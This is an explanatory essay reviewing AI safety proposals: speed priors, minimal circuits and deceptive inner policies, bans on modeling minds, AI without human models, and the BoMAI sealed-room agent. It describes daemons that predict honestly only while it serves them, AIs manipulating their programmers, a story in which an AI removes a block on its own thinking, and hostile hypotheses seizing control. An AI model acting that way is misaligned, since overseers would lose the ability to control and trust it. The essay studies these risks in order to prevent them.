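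The weakest part of the proposal is the assumption that including an agent takes an extra bit. The simulators' program doesn't specify a goal, because its inhabitants and their goals evolve. In Dai's comparison, which Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the program for a simulated planet is about as long as the program for the real one. A larger penalty per bit only magnifies whatever difference in length remains, which could favour either program. It does help if there are many simulations and each takes more bits than the real planet. If each extra bit divides a program's prior probability by 2, a trillion simulations that each take 40 extra bits are together about as likely as the real planet. If each extra bit divides it by 4, the odds against them are about a trillion to one. But if the simulators' program is 30 bits shorter than the ordinary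 one, raising the factor from 2 to 1,024 increases their advantage from a billion to one to about $10^{90}$ to one.

### An inductor that knows it is part of the world

Simulators get some of their advantage from the anthropic update, because they assume that someone is using the prior for an important decision. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers whether an inductor could make this update itself. Her example is an inductor that predicts what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so that its owners can act on the answer a year early.

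Such an inductor would need a realistic picture of nature and of its own place in it, which *Naturalized Induction* describes as the goal of the research programme of that name. It would start by assuming that it is a physical machine receiving data, then try to infer which machine it might be. Simulators would then no longer gain anything by making the same assumption.

Aliens could respond by building their own inductors. Suppose they guess the data the real inductor has received and feed it to a million copies, followed by a message that would let them take control of the owners' system. If the real inductor assigns equal probability to being each of these machines, its probability of being the real one is only about one in a million, so it predicts the aliens' message almost with certainty.

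Taylor argues that counting only inductors on real planets, rather than simulated ones, wouldn't rule out the aliens' influence, because they could use real planets too. There are many galaxies, so the aliens could turn some planets into "zoos" that closely resemble places where life evolves naturally, and hide nanobots there to influence what the person in the room writes.

Natural planets and zoos differ in how much of the universe they can affect. An importance-weighted inductor would give more weight to machines whose owners have more influence. Suppose the owners on the natural planet will eventually affect ten billion star systems, while each of a million zoos affects one. The natural planet would then have 99.99% of the weight.

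The designer has to decide what counts as important before the inductor has learned anything about the universe. Suppose the designer's measure wrongly values a certain kind of empty region as highly as a million star systems. The aliens could give each zoo one of these regions, which would bring the zoos' combined weight to a trillion and reduce the natural planet's share to 1%. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and so was Christiano when she discussed it with him.

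A commenter on her essay objected that an agent with the correct utility function needs no separate measure, giving the same reason Matolcsi gave for asking about expected value. The commenter also saw the same weakness, that aliens could mislead an agent that still has to learn its utility function from a human teacher.

The commenter suggested dealing with this in two stages. The designer would first let hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code using very few bits. If the code is a million bits long, a hypothesis that identifies the AI as "the machine that runs this code" normally has to include all million bits. With the short reference it might need only a few dozen, so the ordinary hypothesis would no longer need a civilisation to identify the machine. This doesn't distinguish the real machine from the aliens' copies, but it could give the two comparable weight.

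The AI would then learn the teacher's goals only for periods in which the ordinary and hostile hypotheses make the same predictions. Such periods must exist, because a hostile hypothesis loses weight whenever it disagrees with the ordinary one and turns out to be wrong. The AI would learn what the teacher wants in the near future but not what the teacher ultimately values. Taylor thought this was a decent approach if such limited goals are enough and the AI is a step towards a better one.

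The last fix she considers is limiting computation. Predicting a person in a room shouldn't require a view about aliens, and modeling only the room takes far less computing than modeling galaxies full of zoos.

### Charging for running time

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it alongside a simpler version of their own:

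$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print it. Doubling the running time halves the weight, so a program's effective length is $\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)$ bits. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that the numerator is $2^{-2\ell(p)}$. It therefore penalizes running time and also counts every bit of length twice, as a low-temperature prior with a factor of 4 does.

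Invented figures for the lamp-post camera show how the priors differ. The last three columns give each program's penalty in bits, and a lower penalty means more weight.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Universal prior | Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs our universe from the beginning | 700 | $2^{330}$ | 700 | 1,030 | 1,730 |
| Runs another universe, whose inhabitants simulate the street | 690 | $2^{360}$ | 690 | 1,050 | 1,740 |
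| Models only the street | 900 | $2^{40}$ | 900 | 940 | 1,840 |
| Works out the physics, then derives a model of the street | 750 | $2^{60}$ | 750 | 810 | 1,560 |

Under the universal prior, the simulators' program has the most weight. Under the simpler speed prior, it falls 110 bits behind the model of the street. Schmidhuber's version ranks the model of the street below both universes because it penalizes the model's greater length twice. The time penalty is logarithmic, so even a program that takes $2^{360}$ steps (more than $10^{108}$) loses only 360 bits.

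Filan and colleagues prove that the combined prior probability of everything that no program can compute within $t$ steps is at most $1/t$. They also prove that if a program's running time grows faster than that of a rival that also fits the data, its share of the weight goes to zero as the data accumulate. The second result doesn't necessarily remove the simulators, because once their universe is running, each new frame may take a fixed number of steps. Their program would then be slower than the model of the street by a large but constant factor.

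#### Reasoning instead of simulating

The last program in the table is the main difficulty. The laws of physics may be short, but a fast approximation that works for streets is long because it contains many shortcuts. Christiano and Dai argued that a program can save bits by including, instead of the shortcuts, the laws and a reasoner that works them out. Such a program is fairly short and fairly fast, but it may contain an agent.

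Cohen replied that a program that only does science should be shorter than one that does science and later turns against its user. Christiano doubted that there is a simple way to specify a good scientist without also specifying something with goals. He thought the only good arguments for a speed penalty apply to a prior that counts only running time and ignores program length, because such a prior could rule out all reasoning.

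Taylor made a related objection to using a speed prior against zoos. A program could take the aliens into account without running their universe, by reasoning abstractly about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo and adjusting its forecast, much as people do when they discuss the simulation argument. Such a program could be both short and fast. A commenter asked how it would work out what the aliens want to output without simulating them, and received no answer. Whether it needs to simulate them probably depends on the forecast. A rough guess about alien motives might be enough to change a yes-or-no answer about whether to switch on an AI, but not to write several pages that would manipulate a particular reader.

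The designer also has to penalize all of a program's computation. An early version of Cohen's design for an AI in a sealed room penalized the steps a world model took while in use, but not the computation needed to write the model down. Christiano pointed out that a program could calculate its predictions for a huge number of future episodes beforehand and store them in a table. That would take only a few more bits and avoid nearly all of the penalty. Cohen later changed the prior.

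#### What the charge does to prediction

The simpler speed prior predicts the true process well if a computer can estimate that process's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Filan and colleagues prove that over $n$ predictions the prior's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities by at most a constant times $\sqrt{n \log n}$. If the process is also deterministic, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

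For Schmidhuber's version, they prove the result only for deterministic sequences and suspect that it fails for random ones. A program that reproduces random data has to contain the random bits, and counting those bits twice roughly squares the probabilities. If 70% of the bits in a random sequence are ones, squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, and after rescaling these to sum to 1, the forecast for a one would be about 84%.

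Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, but neither is practical. The known method for approximating the simpler one takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Filan and colleagues also show, with an argument like Legg's, that polynomial time can't be enough for either. For any fast version of the prior, some fast program would print a sequence that the prior fails to predict, but the prior is supposed to learn to predict whatever fast programs print.

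The penalty also assumes that the world takes little computation to simulate. This assumption is explicit in an account of the speed prior on Serious Science, where the program behind the whole history of our universe is assumed to follow the same distribution. Quantum mechanics is evidence against it. Simulating a quantum computer directly on an ordinary one takes about twice as many steps for each added quantum bit, so a hypothesis that includes a working machine with 300 quantum bits would be penalized by about 300 bits. A predictor with a speed prior would therefore be slow to assign a high probability to such machines working, even if the physics behind them is simple.

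### The smallest circuit for a task

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. A program can repeat the same few lines a billion times, and its length need only grow with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. A circuit needs separate gates for every operation, so its size grows in proportion to the computation it does. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that predicts well only because doing so currently serves its own goals.

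He suspected that it couldn't. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 gates uses 900 to make a forecast and 100 to check whether an honest forecast serves its goals. During training the answer is always yes. Replacing the 100 gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that works just as well and could never decide to stop predicting honestly.

This is hard to turn into a proof, because the forecasting and the scheming may share the same gates. In the extreme case, the circuit could be cryptographically scrambled, so that no efficient procedure could turn it into a smaller one that still works. A smaller circuit might exist anyway, but a proof would have to show this without giving an efficient way to build it.

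One reply described a task where making a circuit smaller gives an agent inside it more freedom. The circuit must predict what a person would say after thinking for a given number of minutes, up to ten. It could simulate all ten minutes and use a selector to read the answer at the right minute, but it would need fewer gates if it always read the answer at the tenth. The smaller circuit still gives correct answers if the simulated person keeps the answer they had at the requested minute whenever the question might be part of training. On any other question, the person can use the extra minutes to do something else. However, the task was always likely to need an agent, because it asks for a prediction of a person.

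In 2019 Evan Hubinger gave a more general argument that the smallest circuit can be deceptive:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. An example is "label this picture, given these labelled examples". For a few tasks a table of answers would be smaller, but a table grows with every new task and a learning algorithm does not.
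2. Suppose that for at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task, which begins by picking one of them at random.
4. A circuit's average score on the combined task is the same as its average over the original set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is also the same.
5. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

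The size penalty applies to the whole circuit, including the search, but not to the policy the search finds. The smallest search may look for policies with short descriptions, which would bring back the problem the penalty was meant to solve.

The proof doesn't use any property of deception. A commenter noticed that it would work for any other feature of a policy, so the argument depends entirely on the first two steps. Another commenter doubted the first step. Engineers use machine learning to recognise pictures because they can't write down a direct method, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody could write down. It might consist of very good shortcuts with no search. Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to do much better than repeatedly moving downhill. This example supports the first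 step but not the second, since a procedure that only moves downhill has no hidden goal.

A designer could try to make the inner search favour small or fast policies too. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* calls this "forwarding" the speed prior and treats it as the central unsolved problem. One attempt used a toy search that runs a growing list of programs in turns, a few steps at a time. The aim was to find a setting at which the fastest search would also find the fastest programs, but the results varied too much to show whether one exists.

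The review also compares ways to measure speed. If a designer penalises only the longest running time, a program that needs 1,000 steps for the hardest input and 100 for an easy one could spend 900 spare steps scheming on the easy one. Penalising the average running time discourages extra steps on every input, but favours tables of memorised answers. If a system can store information from one task to the next, it can spread its scheming over many tasks, incurring only a small penalty in each.

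*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues, more optimistically, that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent training from favouring a network that has the simplest possible goal and conceals it. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger considers a case where a speed penalty helps but may not be enough. A designer wants a program that reports the information in a predictor's internal state. One candidate translates that state directly into an answer, while another runs a model of a human and gives the answer the human would give. The second needs more computation, so a speed penalty counts against it. But the direct translator might be much longer, and Hubinger had found no penalty that favours it without also penalising length. If the translator's length has no limit, the program that models a human may still have the greater weight.

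## An AI forbidden to model minds

Penalties on length and running time apply to every hypothesis, so they can't single out agents. A designer could instead write an explicit rule that lets the AI model rocks, engines and proteins in any amount of detail, but model minds only in a few approved ways. Yudkowsky called such a system a behaviorist genie. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked at a time when scientists lost prestige by talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

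Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that the genie might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology and still know very little about its programmers. On the lamp-post street, it could use a table entry that gives the driver of the grey car a 98% chance of braking for a pedestrian, but it couldn't consider what she is thinking. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* presents the ban on modeling minds as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer and still leave it powerful enough to change the world's situation. The designers would still have to solve most other safety problems, such as getting the AI to accept correction.

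### Five aims and the parts they need

The rule has five aims:

- to keep the AI from creating people inside itself when it models humans
- to keep it from modeling distant superintelligences and alien civilisations
- to keep it from manipulating its programmers
- to keep its own internal processes from being people
- to make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself.

A restriction can serve one of these aims and fail another. A table of braking rates surely isn't a person, but a table of phrases that programmers approve of could help an AI manipulate them, just as the rock-paper-scissors program exploited its opponent using only counts.

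Arbital lists what a designer might need. A test for which computations are persons would have to screen every hypothesis the AI considers, every subprogram it runs and every change it makes to itself. The designer would also need an approved class of human models, a detector for every attempt to model humans or anything they partly affect, and a second detector for models of distant civilisations. The exclusion would have to be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI would not undo it after thinking about its own design.

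The AI might be allowed a better model of its programmers' intentions than of other people's, good enough to understand its instructions but not to manipulate the programmers. This boundary may be hard to find, because knowing what the programmers want is also very useful for manipulating them.

### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky calls the first part a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for any program. It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* observes that a test that clears only rocks meets this standard. But nobody could build an AI out of what that test clears.

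Yudkowsky suggested several tests, a quick one for most of the AI's models and more specific ones for its models of actual people. A program could run if any one test cleared it, so the tests' mistakes add up. If each of ten tests wrongly clears one person in a million, together they may clear as many as ten in a million. In 2008 he had only trivial tests to offer.

Designers can't approve a whole programming language in advance, so they have to check each program separately. In Arbital's example, a large enough model of planets moving under gravity could work as a computer, and the computer could run a person. Designers can't check a program by running it, because any person it contained would already have existed. One commenter adds that even analysing the code might take computations that amount to a person. Designers can't safely hand the problem to an AI either, since an AI that tries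 to work out what consciousness is may create conscious beings along the way.

When Yudkowsky proposed excluding such hypotheses, a commenter asked whether an AI that cuts out part of its hypothesis set is still Bayesian. Another comment pointed out that Bayes' rule works with as few as two hypotheses, and that the quality of the predictions matters more. Another suggestion was that the AI could keep the forbidden hypotheses and reason about them abstractly without running them. That would preserve some predictive power and might spare the simulated people. It would protect the AI less against threats, because an AI can work out what a hostile mind would do, and give in to it, without simulating that mind in detail.

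### Two ways to enforce the rule

In one design, a cleanly built AI, possibly able to rewrite its own code, notices when one of its own modeling problems is about to become a problem about minds and sends it to the approved class of models. Such problems come up constantly. Arbital notes that even reading the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

The other design has a known, fixed algorithm. It doesn't improve itself, and its builders know which models each part can use. They give it little ability to model people, so they mainly have to stop human models from appearing elsewhere, such as in a new subsystem that the AI creates. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI thinks about it, and always reject distant superintelligences and ways to manipulate programmers.

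This takes a lot of vigilance, especially if, as in Arbital's example, the AI asks to open a new human-modeling domain every second. If a monitor needs a minute for each request, 60 people must be at work at any moment, or 180 in three shifts. If they wrongly approved one in 10,000 of the 86,400 daily requests, about nine would get through each day. Most current AI also doesn't fit this design, because nobody decides in advance which models a neural network will learn.

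*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces similar rules that Yudkowsky later put into a work of fiction. The fictional designers also want the AI to keep its reasoning about different subjects separate. While it works out how to build a tool for moving molecules, it shouldn't consult any model of its operators, even a crude one, because many threats come from reasoning that crosses from one subject to another.

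### The basement and the number 333

Both designs rely on epistemic exclusion. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, wrote that nobody had investigated how to do this in a reflectively stable way. He illustrated the difficulty by asking how to make an AI that doesn't know, or want to know, what is in your basement but is very good at predicting everything else in the world.

Suppose there is a freezer in the basement that adds to the electricity bill. An AI that has to predict the bill will do better if it includes a term for "a load that switches on every forty minutes". The term isn't technically a model of the basement, but it plays the same role in the prediction.

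His other example is an AI mathematician that must never learn whether 333 is a prime number. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so the rule of casting out nines shows that it is divisible by 9. The AI would have to ignore this rule whenever it saw 333. It also couldn't multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) without learning the answer, and a list of primes that goes straight from 331 to 337 would reveal it too. There are so many ways to learn this fact that an AI that avoided them all would be bad at arithmetic.

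The same thing happens with people. If nine drivers in ten watch the road and always brake for pedestrians, while one in ten looks at a phone and brakes 80% of the time, the approved entry of 98% is correct on average. On the usual logarithmic score, it loses 0.141 bits per crossing, while a forecaster who knew which drivers were looking at their phones would lose only 0.072.

Suppose that drivers on the phone always drift a little in their lane. The AI is allowed to model the motion of cars in any detail, so it can add a variable called "sideways drift of grey object". This gains 0.069 bits per crossing, or 69 bits after a thousand crossings, which more than offsets the 60 bits it adds to the program's length. The variable tracks what the driver is paying attention to, even though its definition doesn't mention minds. As long as a better model of the driver would improve the forecasts, the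 AI's learning process will keep favouring variables like this one.

When designers block one way of reaching a goal, a capable AI takes the most similar way that is still open, a pattern Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". If they block the direct ways of modeling a human, the next best model is unusually likely to be conscious. A list of permitted models may not prevent this, because a permitted "gravitational model" could contain a hidden encoding of a human.

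But Yudkowsky also thinks that practical uses may not need perfect exclusion. A designer who wants to prevent manipulation can accept a variable for sideways drift. The designer may also accept less accurate traffic predictions, which would give the AI less reason to reconstruct a model of the driver. The basement example is so difficult because it demands complete ignorance of one thing and the best possible predictions of everything else.

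### Why aliens may be easier to leave out

As far as anyone can tell, nothing in the camera's footage depends on aliens, so a disguised variable for them would not improve the model's predictions. According to Arbital, a designer should therefore be able to exclude distant civilisations without damaging the rest of the model. But people affect nearly everything an AI is likely to work on, from traffic to the wording of its instructions.

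A capable AI might still start thinking about aliens on its own. It could wonder why we see none (the Fermi paradox). It could consider whether it is running in a simulation, which would require simulating only the AI, not the whole Earth. Or it could care about what copies of itself do in alien simulations. Arbital accepts that its advice not to think about aliens at all means suppressing a question that a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally ask.

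The fictional designers worry about an AI whose job is to fill a cauldron. It begins to suspect that hostile aliens built its box and will give it the worst possible reward unless it fills the cauldron in a way that influences its operators. As in Yudkowsky's scenario of distant superintelligences, it may also decide that the aliens control most copies of it. Several other safety rules should stop this attack. The designers still prefer an AI that models no other minds, because an accurate model of a mind that breaks the safety rules must break them too, and something could leak out of the model.

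Excluding these hypotheses may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the ordinary account of the street fits the footage just as well. But they are hard to recognise, because the simulators' program has no entry for a civilisation that a detector could search for.

### Would the AI leave the block in place?

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* (2024) argues that an AI that discovers a block on its own thinking has a reason to remove it. Its example is a superintelligence with a limited task and harmless goals, whose makers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. Later, the AI notices that its thinking stops whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to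 its own values.

The AI's makers appear to have installed the block to protect it. But aliens who had already taken control of the AI might have installed the same block and might now be posing as its makers. The AI cares about its real makers, so it feels obliged to rule this out, and it removes the block. Its safety then depends on its own ability to resist manipulation. The essay concludes that designers should work on that resistance directly, though it offers no method and acknowledges obvious objections to generalising from one story.

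The AI in the story has to think about aliens to suspect them, so its block was already failing. And an AI whose block was reflectively stable wouldn't want to find out what it hid. The argument is stronger against a block that engineers add to an AI that otherwise wants to know everything relevant to its goals. It also applies more to the self-policing design than to the fixed algorithm, which can't rewrite itself.

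### What the need for a rule would reveal

Christiano could imagine the behaviorist genie becoming relevant one day, but thought it too unlikely to be worth studying until researchers ran out of urgent problems. In his comments on Arbital, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of capability for the sake of safety. For that to happen, every other reasonable way to control AI would first have to fail, and either the world would have to become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group would have to take it over.

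He also doubted that the rule would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its designers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. Losing control at that point would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in some other way even if the AI never thought about people.

Christiano also dismissed the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence. One of his reasons was that an AI with enough computing power to run such a simulation would also be thinking about how to think. The problem would then be whether it judges its own robustness correctly, which designers have to solve anyway. He added that researchers should hold warnings that sound crazy to a higher standard of proof, or nobody will listen to the well-founded ones.

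Yudkowsky gave the reply about a limited AI with something smaller and unrestrained running inside it. He agreed that he wouldn't start with this scenario when talking to people who already have trouble taking AI risk seriously.

His reply gives a reason to keep limited AIs away from distant minds, but it doesn't answer the objection about people. A designer could argue that the first powerful AI will probably have bugs, scary or not, and that the harm they do depends on what the AI knows.

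### AI that works without human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more effort into AI that does useful work without modeling people. They didn't propose a ban, and expected this work to continue alongside work on AI that does model people. Because engineers may build something slightly different from what they intended, every design close to the intended one should be safe. If a bug flips a plus sign to a minus in the AI's objective, the result seems much less bad when the objective is about solving puzzles than when it is about what people value. An AI that accurately represents human values also gives others something to threaten.

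A numerical example illustrates their argument about independent audits. Suppose half of an AI's transit designs are good, and human judges approve 95% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the judges, perhaps 10% of the bad designs also get through, so an approved design is good with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the AI knows the judges well enough to get 90% of its bad designs past them, that probability falls to about 51%, barely above the 50% the city could assume without any review.

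Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove this problem. When judges reject a design, engineers modify the AI and try again. If the AI keeps producing bad designs and each has a 10% chance of fooling the judges, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the first seven will. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only when engineers modify the AI, not every time the AI searches for a design.

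They also acknowledge that someone has to tell the AI what to do, and that it's hard to specify a complicated task without referring to what people want. A transit system is for passengers, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever made them. Modeling humans might also be the best way to get good performance. They conclude that designers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done either very well or not at all.

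Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the reasoning but thought AI systems would keep using human models. He counted the information an AI needs in bits, each of which halves the set of behaviours it might choose. An instruction to avoid side effects provides only a few bits. To pick the one plan a city wants out of a million, the AI needs about 20 bits, and anything that supplies them is knowledge about people. The most useful AI systems will be the ones that get the most of these bits, so a system without human models will be less useful.

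Shah thought that methods such as limiting an AI's side effects or keeping it in a box seem to need no human models only because their defenders argue for their safety, not their usefulness. He thought people could get by without human models only with strong global coordination, or if one group got far ahead of everyone else. Even then, the group's AI would have to help secure the world without being able to predict how society would respond, so humans would have to make the plans and use the AI to develop new technology.

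### Only science and engineering

Some researchers have proposed an AI that works only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM AI). It would learn from simulations and formal problems instead of human writing. A program can learn Go by playing against itself without a model of a human player, and Garrabrant thought something similar might be possible for parts of physics and mathematics. One use he suggested was brain scanning, as a step towards running careful human reasoning on a computer.

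By the time Garrabrant discussed this with Shah, his main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He was very pessimistic about oversight in general, but thought that after perhaps twenty years of real effort, overseers might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. If the AI's job requires it to think about people, overseers would have to tell whether it is doing that job or trying to manipulate them, and he saw no hope of that.

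Oversight also gives the AI information about people. An AI learns little about its judges if they grade only its answers to physics problems, but if they also grade its reasoning, it learns what they find convincing. Shah accepted this point, which he had not appreciated before. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a number he said he made up, but would add only about 1% to an AI for sales or marketing, which has to understand people anyway.

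Without that feedback, the AI has to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and it may end up thinking in ways nobody can follow. Garrabrant thought the two risks were different in kind and wanted people to work on both. Shah thought plans based on human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Shah also expected a STEM AI to become less safe as it became more capable. One that is somewhat smarter than humans probably couldn't deceive people it knows nothing about. A far more capable one might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could then learn about humans quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend anyone to use such a system forever.

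A listener asked about an AI that understands agents in general but has never heard of humans. It might attack whatever agent is running its box. Garrabrant found this scary too, though less so than an AI that models people. He didn't know whether a system could solve very hard scientific problems without thinking about agents at all.

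## Sealed-room agents and question-answering oracles

An AI that knows a lot about people might still be safe if it had nothing to gain by influencing them. Two containment proposals try to remove the incentive. One puts a reward-seeking agent in a sealed room with a human operator and ends its task when the door opens. The other rewards a question-answering system only when nobody reads its answer. Both leave hypotheses about other agents in the world model, so their safety depends on what the system believes about the agents outside.

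### An agent that stops caring when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), a variant of AIXI. Like AIXI, it is far too demanding for any real computer. The agent runs on a machine in a sealed room and prints text on a screen. The operator, who is locked in with it, types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Each session is an episode with a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for each remaining step.

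The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are settled. An ordinary reward-maximiser might have an incentive to take over the world to control its own rewards, but a takeover by this agent would come too late to change the episode's rewards.

The agent also has to learn how its surroundings work. If it explored out of curiosity, it might do something terrible just to see whether that brings a reward. So a human mentor, who is not the operator, sometimes takes over for a whole episode and chooses the agent's actions. The probability that this happens in episode $i$ is

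$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the amount the agent expects to learn from the mentor's episode, about both the world and the mentor's policy, and $\eta$ is a constant. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

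$\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, which measures how much there is to learn. $w(\mu)$ and $w(\pi^h)$ are the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Because the sum is finite, the mentor's share of the episodes falls towards zero. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

The bound is finite but may be enormous. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-700}$, the right-hand side is more than $10^{210}$ times $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The result also requires the true environment and the mentor's policy to be among the agent's hypotheses. The environment includes an operator who lives in a world full of people, so the result doesn't apply to an agent whose hypotheses leave people out.

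### Making the agent believe that the room is sealed

The seal makes outside influence useless to the agent, but the agent also has to believe this. Under one hypothesis, the agent's reward is the number the operator types, and under another, it is the number in the computer's memory a year later. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. An agent that believed the second would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would eventually change the stored number.

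Cohen and colleagues choose a prior that works against such hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a machine with two working tapes. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the machine has only the other tape, which has $\ell$ cells. A machine with $S$ internal states gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}}{S^2 N_S}$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Every extra cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$. A hypothesis can save cells by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and bringing it up to date afterwards. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to try to change it.

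Suppose a hypothesis that keeps the outside world moving needs 100 more cells than one that freezes it, but has a 40-bit advantage because its machine has fewer states. Suppose also that an accurate model of the room needs 800 more cells than a crude one.

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for 100 extra cells | 15 bits | 100 bits |
| Position of the moving-world hypothesis | 25 bits ahead | 60 bits behind |
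| Penalty for the accurate model's 800 extra cells | 122 bits | 800 bits |

A small β therefore favours the frozen world, but the agent then needs more evidence before it adopts an accurate model of anything complicated.

In the paper, a hypothesis is benign if its reward corresponds to something in the real world that the agent's actions in that episode can't affect by way of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on benign hypotheses for good approaches one. The proof has three steps:

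1. The agent's leading hypothesis eventually becomes accurate about everything that will follow from the agent's own behaviour.
2. If β is small enough, the leading hypothesis will probably, from some episode on, use no more memory than the true one.
3. By assumption, every hypothesis that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory than the true one, so the leading hypothesis must be benign.

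The third step is the Space Requirements Assumption, and most of the argument depends on it. As a first check, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten control tasks on a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Its widest layer had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two walking tasks with 24 variables.

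This is weak evidence. The two walking tasks have the same number of variables, but their networks differ fourfold in width, and different people built the networks for different purposes. The assumption is about adding surroundings to a single task, which Cohen and colleagues suggest testing next.

### What the reviewers found

In 2019 Cohen posted an early version online under the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for the best comments. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for an argument about simulated aliens. Christiano won $90 for showing that hypotheses could escape the penalty by computing their predictions in advance, and $35 for a point related to Dai's.

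The early version penalised computing time instead of memory, so the true account of the room would start with a very low weight, because its quantum physics is slow to compute. Dai pointed out that the agent might not see enough data in any reasonable time for this account to become the most probable. Until then, the most probable hypothesis might describe an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and predicts the operator with methods it invented. At some point, the superintelligence would make the agent print something that takes control of the operator's mind.

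Cohen replied that a hypothesis containing only the aliens' prediction method would be faster than one that also contains the aliens, so it should win. Dai answered that the one with the aliens might be shorter. He gave the analogy of a robot stranded on a planet with no technology. Complete instructions for getting it to another star would be very long, because they would have to include every invention along the way. The shortest program that gets it there is probably a general intelligence with some reason to go. Similarly, specifying an alien with a reason to predict humans may take fewer bits than writing out a good method of predicting them. If the time penalty is mild enough for real physics to win, the aliens' slowness hardly matters either. Christiano made the related point that aliens could start from simple physics and work out fast approximations, as in the argument against speed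 priors.

Cohen also argued that simulators would find it harder to control his agent than an ordinary Bayesian predictor, because his agent acts only on its single most probable hypothesis. He thought a group of simulators with a fiftieth of the total weight in a mixture might be able to take over the world, whereas in his design they couldn't pool their weight and one of them would have to be the most probable. Christiano doubted that this helps much, since by the same reasoning the single simplest hypothesis would usually contain simulators too. Cohen put the chance that simulators would at some point dominate the early version at about one in five, which he considered high enough to concede the point.

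Dai then asked whether a small β would keep the agent safe, since the penalty on a hypothesis is fixed while the benefits of accuracy grow with every episode, so any β eventually lets in more elaborate hypotheses. Cohen answered that the penalty only has to outweigh any advantage in simplicity that a malign hypothesis has over an equally accurate harmless one, not the benefits of accuracy. He suggested starting with a severe penalty and slowly allowing more computation until the agent reaches human level. Dai replied that nobody knows how wide the safe range is, or whether an agent within it would be clever enough to be useful.

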